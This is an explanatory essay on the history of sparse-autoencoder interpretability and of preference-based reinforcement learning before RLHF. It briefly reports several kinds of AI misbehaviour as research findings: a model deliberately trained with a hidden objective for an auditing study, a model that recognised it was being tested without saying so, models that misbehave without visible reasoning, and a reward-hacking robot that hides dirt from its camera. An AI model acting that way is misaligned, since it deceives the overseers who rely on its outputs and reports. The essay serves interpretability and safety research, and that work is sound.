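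Sparse coding already covered dictionaries with more features than the representation has dimensions. Yun's program would run with 500 columns or 5,000, so a programmer working from the 2021 paper could change the dictionary's size by changing a setting. Bricken and colleagues varied the size from 512 features for 512 neurons up to 131,072. If Yun's dictionary was undercomplete, Anthropic's larger dictionaries were new as an experiment on a transformer, but the method for learning them already existed.

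### What the early papers left out

Yun and colleagues changed the text to see how the factors responded, but they didn't test whether changing a factor would affect BERT's output. They could have subtracted factor 30's contribution from the vectors partway through the network, run the remaining layers, and checked whether BERT's predictions of hidden words changed. Without this test, we can't rule out that a factor describes a regularity in the text that shows up in the activations but that the network never uses. The studies of word vectors couldn't have run this test on a table of vectors alone, because a table has no later layers.

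In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tested the causal effects of features. For instance, removing a feature that was active on apostrophes mainly made a following "s" less likely. They described their approach as similar to Yun's, so the causal evidence is one of the clearer differences between the two papers.

The difference in scale is less clear. Yun's run processed 40 million word vectors, counting repeats, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, 200 times as many. But the language model they analyzed had only one layer, compared with BERT's twelve. Cunningham and colleagues trained the dictionaries for one of their main experiments on a collection of about 7 million activations, fewer than Yun's run processed.

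Faruqui and Arora wanted to improve word vectors or understand them better, and Yun and colleagues wanted a visualization tool that might teach linguists and engineers something new. None of them presented the work as a way to keep advanced AI under control, so judged by its stated motives, it belongs to mainstream machine learning.

### A quiet reception before late 2022

Synced (2021), a news site about AI research, covered the preprint of the 2021 paper in April of that year, two months before the workshop. There is little evidence of attention after that. In their history of the subject, Bricken and colleagues go directly from Yun's paper to Anthropic's own *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, and list no other use of dictionary learning on a transformer in between. Their survey is short and comes from inside the alignment community, so it may have missed some mainstream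 work. As of August 2024, the software directory Ecosyste.ms recorded two stars and no copies by other users for the project's website, with no updates since November 2021. This is also weak evidence, because it concerns the demonstration page and not the code or the paper. A citation count would be better evidence than any of these.

The clearest case of someone building on the paper is a later post by credwood, who adapted Yun's code to GPT-family models and called the paper the most promising work in the field so far. The post is undated, but it describes Anthropic's public results as still limited to toy models, which places it between September 2022 and October 2023. credwood became interested in the subject through Anthropic's hints about compressed sensing, and didn't have the computing power to train a dictionary for a GPT model.

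Anthropic's results also prompted the first sparse autoencoder work in the alignment community. In December 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which cites those results as the reason to look for a way to identify features. The report begins with artificial data whose true features were known, although Yun and colleagues had already applied a learned dictionary to a working language model.

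## What did alignment researchers add with sparse autoencoders, and has it held up?

Alignment researchers began with a theory of why a dictionary might need more directions than a network has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list W*x* and then rebuild the original as ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*). One experiment used five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

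This arrangement depends on sparsity, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose each of the five directions has a squared length of 1.45 and each output has a bias of −0.45. If one feature is active with a value of 1, its own output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The outputs for the two neighboring corners are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and those for the two far corners are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The network has rebuilt five numbers from two, although values below 1 would come out too low. If two features on corners that aren't neighbors are active, both of their outputs fall to zero, and the inactive feature between them gets 0.45. Two or more features overlap only 8% of the time if each is active on a tenth of the inputs, but 81% of the time if each is active on half of them, which makes the arrangement useless.

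Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because each neuron must take part in several features if the features outnumber the neurons. It also gave researchers a reason to look for an overcomplete dictionary in a network's activations. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had already described the senses of a word as lying in superposition in its vector, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites Arora's paper alongside Anthropic's for the idea. Elhage's team added an account of when training produces superposition, but they demonstrated it in artificial networks, so their results don't show how much superposition a language model contains.

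### From artificial data to a language model

In Conjecture's interim report of December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether a sparse autoencoder could undo this compression. They made artificial activations from twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, with only a few directions active at a time. They trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on these activations and compared each true direction with the nearest learned one. The match was almost perfect when the dictionary had between one and eight times as many directions as the data, as long as the penalty suited the dictionary's size. This slightly surprised them, although they cited a textbook proof that minimizing the L1 norm can recover such features.

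The researchers' results on a small six-layer language model were unclear. Nobody knew that model's true features, so they relied on indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes agreed. These signs differed so much from those in the artificial data that the researchers called for more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

Two teams had clearer success in the autumn of 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder features in two small open models. They had one language model describe when each feature was active, then measured how well another could predict the feature's activity from that description. The features scored higher than the model's raw coordinates and the directions found by principal component analysis.

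Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest language model they did not understand, which had a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained multiple dictionaries on it and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

The researchers had first tried to avoid the problem by training language models to have sparse activations from the start, and found that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict which of four equally common words comes next. If the neuron is on only before word A, the model gives the right word a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise splits the probability evenly among three words. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on before both A and B, the model always splits the probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore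 favors the neuron with two unrelated meanings.

Bricken and colleagues also tried several classical dictionary-learning methods before settling on an autoencoder, partly because of scale. Yun and colleagues' classical program would have needed more than a year on one graphics card to process the experiment's 8 billion activations. Bricken and colleagues also worried that classical methods might be too strong. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, and a network can't solve such a problem inside one layer, so a powerful algorithm might extract features that the network can't use. An autoencoder's one-pass encoder works much like a layer of the network, so it should read the activations about as well as the network does. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating the amortization gap, but they presented it as a concern and not as something they had observed.

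### What the features did

Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons in several ways. A rater scored each one on how specific and consistent an explanation it allowed. Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to predict which words that feature or neuron would make more likely. The team also trained a second language model on the same data from a different random start and searched it for the closest match to each feature and neuron.

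| Comparison | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median interpretability rating, out of 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude's accuracy at picking the words that become more likely (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second model | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The correlations suggest that the features aren't accidents of one training run. The features may have had higher correlations than the neurons partly because each feature had 4,096 candidates for its closest match, while each neuron had 512.

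Their most detailed case was a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words), but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron behaved this way, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its maximum, the model produced text that matched their interpretation. The autoencoder had learned only from the activations, not from their effect on the model's predictions, so these results were independent evidence that the network used the feature. Yun and colleagues had no such evidence for their factors.

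The dictionary didn't capture everything the layer did. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as deleting the layer. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features and the same sparsity penalty, reduced this to 5.5%.

Larger dictionaries also divided one feature into several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. At least some of the splits were informative, because one of the three base64 features responded to strings that encode ordinary text. But if a larger dictionary always divides the features further, it is hard to say which set the network really uses. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set exists and that smaller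 dictionaries summarize it.

### Larger models in 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the network. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery or security flaws in code. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active.

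OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Leo Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They used the top-k rule that Makhzani and Frey had introduced in 2013, and lowered the share of features that never activated to 7%. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. In August Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, which let academics study features without paying to train a dictionary.

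### What the community added and how much it sped things up

The alignment community inherited both the basic method and the use of a learned dictionary on a transformer. It added training tricks, such as resetting units that had stopped responding, and scaled the method up to commercial models. Its more important scientific contributions were the theory of superposition, which predicted that an overcomplete dictionary would be needed, and tests in which researchers changed a feature and observed the model's output. Researchers had long tested individual neurons this way by switching them off, but doing it with features from a dictionary was new.

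The timing suggests the community also accelerated the work. Between 2015 and 2021, a few scattered papers applied sparse dictionaries to language, and the one on a full transformer attracted little attention. In the two years after *Toy Models of Superposition*, three leading AI companies trained such dictionaries, two of them on their own commercial models. Growing staff contributed to this increase. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that their team had grown and could take on more. By November 2026, sparse autoencoders were among the foundations of most interpretability tools, according to Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026).

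The early teams' stated reasons are better evidence of the influence of Anthropic's theory than a rise after 2022. Conjecture cited the theory as the motive for its experiments, and Bricken and colleagues described the early reports on sparse autoencoders as responses to it. The rise alone isn't enough evidence, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew people to every kind of research on language models. Several teams arrived at the same method within a year, so no single team was indispensable. They weren't fully independent, though, since Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken for comments on its report.

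It seems plausible that alignment researchers brought this work forward by a few years, but not by decades, given how many people were looking for ways to understand language models after 2022. Yun's team already had the method, the transformer and two pioneers of sparse coding in 2021. However, two and a half years passed between their preprint and Anthropic's paper, and Bricken and colleagues' history lists no mainstream follow-up in that time.

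### Tests against random networks and simpler methods

By 2025 researchers had moved from asking whether autoencoders found readable features to asking whether those features were useful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The features received automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models, so a high score is weak evidence of what a trained network has learned.

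Bricken and colleagues had already run a related control by shuffling their model's weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the team couldn't make much sense of the others. A random network still carries information about which token it received, so single-token features survive and are easy to describe. Heap's result therefore counts against the automated scores more than against the features. It doesn't weaken the Arabic-script experiment, which relied on what happened when the researchers changed the feature.

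*AxBench* (January 2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models toward a chosen concept and of detecting that concept in text. Asking the model in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best methods for detection was to use the difference between the average activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it as a direction. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. Dana Arad and colleagues replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong features, because a feature that is active on texts about a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two to three times and came close to methods trained on labeled examples. This result answers much of the criticism on steering, but not on detection.

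In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification tasks, using either raw activations or autoencoder features. They included cases with few examples, wrong labels, classes of very unequal size and distribution shift, since a small set of meaningful features ought to help most when data are poor. The features gave no consistent advantage. A month later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They had used autoencoder features to detect harmful requests, including kinds of attack that weren't in the training data, but ordinary probes on raw activations did better. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still considered them useful for some purposes.

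Kenny Peng and colleagues defended autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). A probe needs labeled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, and all of these comparisons began with such examples. Yun and colleagues had made the same objection to probes in 2021. It is a good defense, but it sets a lower goal for autoencoders, since one hope had been to use them to monitor models for known dangers such as deception.

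There is some evidence that sparse autoencoders help with discovery. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to get the model to reveal the objective, so the autoencoders account for only part of the success.

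Some attempts to improve sparse autoencoders returned to older sparse coding methods. In 2024 Google DeepMind's team kept the dictionary from a trained autoencoder but calculated the codes with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit. Like the encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, gradient pursuit restores the subtraction step that a single pass lacks. Limiting the number of rounds also partly addresses the worry that a classical solver might be too strong.

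### Are individual neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire raised a more basic challenge. He and Olah had found the circuit that superposition was first proposed to explain, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argues that they misread the evidence. In that circuit, from the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They had thought that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now finds that none do. The best-known polysemantic neuron in the same network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to a report on the news site newsroomamerica.com (2026).

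Early researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He attributes most remaining oddities to neurons that expand to related meanings. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also made preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main function, and about 7% had two related functions. He warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation can be and still be included.

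If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly without first training a dictionary. Others were more skeptical. Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher who worked on *AxBench*, called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

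Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing them from closely related text would be harder.

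The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons per token each one needed to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Sparsity of this kind doesn't make a large model easy to follow, even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning.

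A sparse autoencoder gives a much shorter but less complete description than neurons do. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons come to about 4,600 per layer, whereas Templeton's dictionaries used fewer than 300 features per token at one point inside Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

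Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that part of the disagreement depends on whether one examines a neuron's inputs or its output. Earlier studies mostly examined what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap examined what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model was active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron contributed the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those represented concepts related to the fact.

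A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Like autoencoder features, neurons are weaker than a trained classifier when someone already knows what to look for.

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, there could still be superposition elsewhere in a network. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer. In GPT-2, 36,864 neurons add to a total with only 768 numbers, so the total would then have to carry 48 times as many meanings as it has dimensions. Cunningham's and Templeton's dictionaries were for this running total, so the new findings don't make them redundant. The findings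 are a greater challenge to Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, which they trained on a layer of neurons to replace the neurons as the unit of study. But their model had only 512 neurons in one layer, and Cammarata's best evidence comes from much larger models, so both could be right about the networks they examined.

### The labs' changing priorities

Two of the companies that had invested most in sparse autoencoders have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In December 2025, Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly and measure. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), saying they now favor work likely to help AI safety immediately or within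 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehavior.

Neither change of direction shows that sparse features are unreal. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgent uses, although he also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Meanwhile, other tools have become better at producing output that an investigator can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This is still an autoencoder, but with ordinary text in place of the sparse code. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it helped Anthropic find cases in which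 the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

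## How did machines learn from human preferences before 2017?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a way of turning comparisons into numbers that the psychologist Louis Thurstone described in 1927. He wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people consider a crime. Most people find it hard to rate a crime's seriousness with a number, but they can say which of two crimes is worse. Thurstone assumed that each item has a true score and that a person's impression of it varies around that score in a bell curve. In his model, a person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment, so people often disagree about items with similar scores.

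In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry analyzed comparisons with a simpler formula, in which r is an item's score:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.731. Thurstone's model gives 0.760 for the same scores if each impression has a standard deviation of 1. In 1929, before Bradley and Terry, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used a model equivalent to theirs to rank chess players.

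Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give a probability of 0.731. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one item is than another, but not whether either is good.

To estimate the scores, a program starts with guesses and adjusts them to make the recorded choices more probable. When A's score is 2 and B's is 1, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 0.731. If the person does pick A, the program widens the gap by a small step proportional to the remaining 0.269. If the person picks B, it narrows the gap by a step proportional to 0.731, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. In 2005 Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network this way to rank web pages in search results. Their network calculated each score from a description of the page and the query, so it could also score pages that nobody had compared.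 Modern reward models are trained the same way to score behavior or text, so the method was about twelve years old by 2017.

### Rewards that nobody could write down

In many tasks, the numbers a designer chooses as rewards are arbitrary. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a simulated cancer treatment in which earlier researchers had scored a patient's death at −60. No medical fact determines that number, but it affects how much risk of death the program will accept in exchange for a smaller tumor. In soccer, a corner kick is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much.

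People often record judgments of quality without numbers. Chess books, for example, mark moves with symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. Fürnkranz and colleagues pointed out that chess programs based on reinforcement learning had ignored this information and learned only by playing against themselves.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes other problems with numerical rewards. Designers often add extra rewards to guide the agent toward the goal, but these are hard to balance against the goal itself. An agent may also collect its reward without doing the task, like a cleaning robot that covers up dirt so that its camera can't see it. The survey cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, for this last problem. Alignment researchers' arguments had therefore reached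 this literature by 2017, but the earlier work had begun for other reasons.

One existing method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, so it requires an expert who can perform the task. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked on swarms of small robots as part of a European project, and nobody can demonstrate how one robot in a swarm should move. The desired behavior is also a property of the whole swarm, so it doesn't directly determine what reward a single robot should get. Their 2011 paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, therefore required only an expert who could tell which of two behaviors was better.

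### What people compare and what the program learns

Wirth and colleagues sorted the methods by what the person compares. Comparing two actions in the same situation is hard because the person has to foresee where each will lead. Comparing two situations is slightly easier but still requires foresight. Comparing two trajectories, complete records of what the agent did and what happened, is easiest for the person and was the most common choice. It leaves more work for the program, which must determine which of perhaps hundreds of steps made one trajectory better.

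The survey also sorted methods by what the program learns from the answers. The program can adjust a policy directly, learn to predict which of two actions people would prefer, or learn a utility function, which scores every behavior. With a utility function, the program can evaluate new behavior without asking anyone, then use ordinary reinforcement learning to find behavior with a high score. Standard RLHF follows this last design, with a reward model as the utility function.

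### Ranking the available actions

Fürnkranz and colleagues used the second approach, predicting preferences between actions. Their program starts with a random policy and a sample of situations. In each situation it simulates every available action several times, following the current policy afterward, and compares the outcomes in pairs. Each comparison becomes a training example of the form "in this situation, action *a* is better than action *b*". The program then trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions.

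In a new situation, each classifier splits one vote between the two actions it compares, and the program takes the action with the largest total. Suppose a robot can go left, stay or go right. If the classifiers split the vote 0.8 to 0.2 for left over staying, 0.7 to 0.3 for left over right, and 0.9 to 0.1 for staying over right, then left gets 1.5 votes, staying 1.1 and right 0.4, so the robot goes left. The program then repeats the simulations with the improved policy.

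Label ranking, which came from research on preference learning, has two advantages over a method that learns only the single best action. It can use a comparison between two actions even if nobody knows which action is best overall. It also allows for outcomes that can't be ranked against each other, for example when one cancer treatment leaves a smaller tumor and another is less toxic.

The method needs one classifier for each pair of actions, which limits how many actions it can handle. With *k* actions, it needs *k*(*k* − 1)/2 classifiers, or 45 for ten actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues advised against using the method for very large sets of actions. A language model that chooses among 50,000 possible tokens at each step would need about 1.25 billion classifiers, so this research could not have led directly to chatbots.

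*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011), a first version of the work, appeared at the same European conference as Akrour's first paper. So two groups found different ways to replace numerical rewards with preferences at about the same time.

### Learning a score for whole trajectories

Akrour's 2011 method resembles RLHF more closely. The robot demonstrates a behavior, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program then fits a utility function to the rankings and searches for a behavior with higher utility to demonstrate next.

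A small neural network controlled the robot, turning readings from eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. To describe a demonstration in a form that a program could score, the researchers grouped similar combinations of sensor readings and motor commands into clusters and recorded the share of time the robot spent in each one. These shares form a list of numbers, *u*, and the estimated utility is a weighted sum, *w* · *u*. A positive weight means that the robot spends more time in that cluster when it behaves better.

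The program chose weights that put each preferred demonstration at least 1 point above the one it was preferred to where possible, with a penalty for each shortfall. This is a standard ranking method based on support vector machines. The program then tried about 70 variations of the controller on its own and demonstrated to the expert only the one with the best combination of estimated utility and novelty.

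In a simulated maze, this program needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the target area, compared with 140 for a version that used the expert's rankings directly without learning a utility function. When two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, learning a utility function reduced the number of demonstrations needed about tenfold. The program learned very little when it predicted preferences from the 121 weights of the network controlling the robot instead of from the robot's behavior, because a small change in a weight can completely change what the robot does.

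The 2011 method penalizes a wrong ranking differently from the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models. The table shows the penalty each assigns to a single comparison. For the two statistical models, this is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed outcome.

| Score of the preferred item minus score of the other | Support vector machine | Thurstone | Bradley and Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
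| −1 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

A programmer could swap one preference formula for another by changing a few lines of code. The survey by Wirth and colleagues lists seven variants, including one from 2016 that combined the Bradley-Terry formula with a simple count of errors. The choice of formula therefore doesn't distinguish RLHF from earlier work.

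### Choosing which question to ask

People's time is expensive, so researchers looked for the most useful comparison to request next. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, adapted a rule from research on recommendation systems. Many different weights *w* usually fit the answers so far. For a candidate trajectory *u* and the best trajectory so far, *u**, the rule calculates

EUS(*u*) = average over plausible *w* of max(*w* · *u*, *w* · *u**)

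This is the utility the expert can expect after choosing the better of the new candidate and the best trajectory so far. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and the best trajectory so far scores 5 under both. A cautious candidate that scores 5.5 under both has an expected utility of 5.5. A risky candidate that scores 8 under one and 2 under the other has an average score of 5, but its expected utility after the choice is 6.5, because the expert will keep the old trajectory if the new one scores 2. The program therefore demonstrates the risky candidate.

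Averaging over all plausible weights would take too long, so Akrour and colleagues approximated the average with two sets of weights, one for each possible answer. They tested the program on the cancer simulation and on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In both, the program needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning. The latter started from an expert's demonstration and needed 2 rounds on the cancer task and 7 on the car.

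*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that allowed for mistakes in the user's feedback. It assumed that a user comparing two behaviors always answers correctly when their difference in utility is larger than some threshold, and answers more randomly as the difference shrinks. At half the threshold, the user is assumed to be right 75% of the time. The program learned to balance a pole on a cart in an average of 2 interactions and to keep a simulated bicycle upright in 15. It also taught Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall, to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. This took 10 interactions when the robot had 13 possible states and 24 when it had 20.

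The simulated users made more mistakes when the program underestimated their competence, because it then learned more slowly and kept showing them poor behaviors that were hard to tell apart. Akrour and colleagues concluded that the early comparisons matter most.

### Comparing short clips

Watching whole demonstrations takes time. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead had the expert compare short clips that began in the same situation. Most clips were 10 steps long. Those in the bicycle experiment were 300 steps, which was still only a few seconds of riding. The 2017 Christiano paper also used short clips.

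Wilson and colleagues learned a policy directly, without a utility function. They assumed the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what this policy would do. Suppose the first clip differs from what the target policy would do by 1 unit on average, and the second by 2. With noise of 1 unit, the expert picks the first clip with probability Φ(1), or 0.84, where Φ gives the area under the bell curve up to a given point. This is Thurstone's curve applied to distances instead of scores. The program starts with a broad range of possible policies and uses Bayes' rule to favor those that make the expert's answers likely.

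The program had two methods for choosing questions. The first draws two plausible policies and asks for a comparison if they would behave very differently. The second generates many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the program's estimates most. On the mountain car task, 50 questions chosen by the second method worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing questions carefully helped little on the bicycle task or the task of swinging a two-part robot into a handstand, because random questions already worked well.

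Comparing clips made each judgment easier, but Wilson's method required the researchers to supply a measure of distance between clips, which Wirth and colleagues consider hard to define in many tasks. They also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen situation. For the bicycle task, they had to restrict the clips to situations in which the bicycle was still nearly balanced, because from most other positions it would fall whatever the rider did, and a comparison would reveal almost nothing.

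### Ratings from people and comparisons of driving

Researchers at the University of Texas had already used ratings instead of comparisons. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watched a program play Tetris and gave it positive or negative feedback. The program learned to predict this feedback for each possible move and then made the move with the highest predicted rating. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it didn't add up expected future rewards, because a trainer who approves of a move has presumably already considered its consequences.

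Knox and Stone wanted to let people teach machines without programming them, and to reduce the number of trials needed in areas such as driving and investing, where mistakes can be serious. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they had people, including some from outside computer science, train a program to play Tetris by giving it feedback. The trainers practiced for about 10 minutes and then trained the program for about 15. By its third game the program cleared more than 50 lines on average, a level that the best self-taught programs took about ten times as long to reach. Those programs could eventually play far better, but only after many more games.

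TAMER's learned predictor of human feedback is a reward model in today's sense, so the idea dates back to at least 2008. TAMER also used real people from the start. However, someone had to watch the program while it learned, and a trainer who became stricter as its play improved might rate the same move differently from one game to the next. Choosing the better of two examples of play doesn't require a consistent rating scale.

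Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley returned to comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), a study of simulated driving. A person saw two ways for a car to drive through the same traffic and chose one. The program modeled the choice with the Bradley-Terry formula and a reward equal to a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. It constructed each new pair of trajectories, rather than selecting from existing ones, so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. The team tested the method on volunteers.

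Sadigh presented this work in July 2017, a month after Christiano's preprint appeared, so she almost certainly developed it independently. Her stated reasons were practical, since people can't easily demonstrate how a robot arm with many joints should move or say how many points a maneuver deserves. One of her coauthors, Anca Dragan, also belonged to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group founded the year before. Classified by lead author and stated motives, the paper still belongs to mainstream robotics, but Dragan's involvement shows how close the two communities were by then.

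### Why the methods stayed small

By 2017 researchers had all the main parts of RLHF but had tested them almost entirely on small problems. According to Wirth and colleagues, typical methods needed just 5 to 40 preferences to find the best policy in standard exercises like the mountain car. These tasks had only a few variables, though, and the researchers had usually given the program a suitable description of them.

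The most serious obstacle to learning from human preferences before 2017 was that most programs could learn only a weighted sum of features that somebody had chosen in advance. In one of the largest applications, Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz used the annotations in chess databases to train a program that evaluates positions. The program came close to a good handcrafted evaluation, but the best results required 2.12 million preferences, even though each position was described by only 15 features chosen beforehand.

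Akrour's clusters avoided handpicked features, but their number could grow quickly. With eight sensors and two motors, halving the width of the clusters could multiply their number by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so the approach would have been impractical for raw video. Recording only the share of time spent in each cluster also discards the order of events and any information about which states are close together. Akrour and colleagues blamed this kind of description for slow learning in 2014, when their program needed 30 interactions to learn a grid of only 25 squares.

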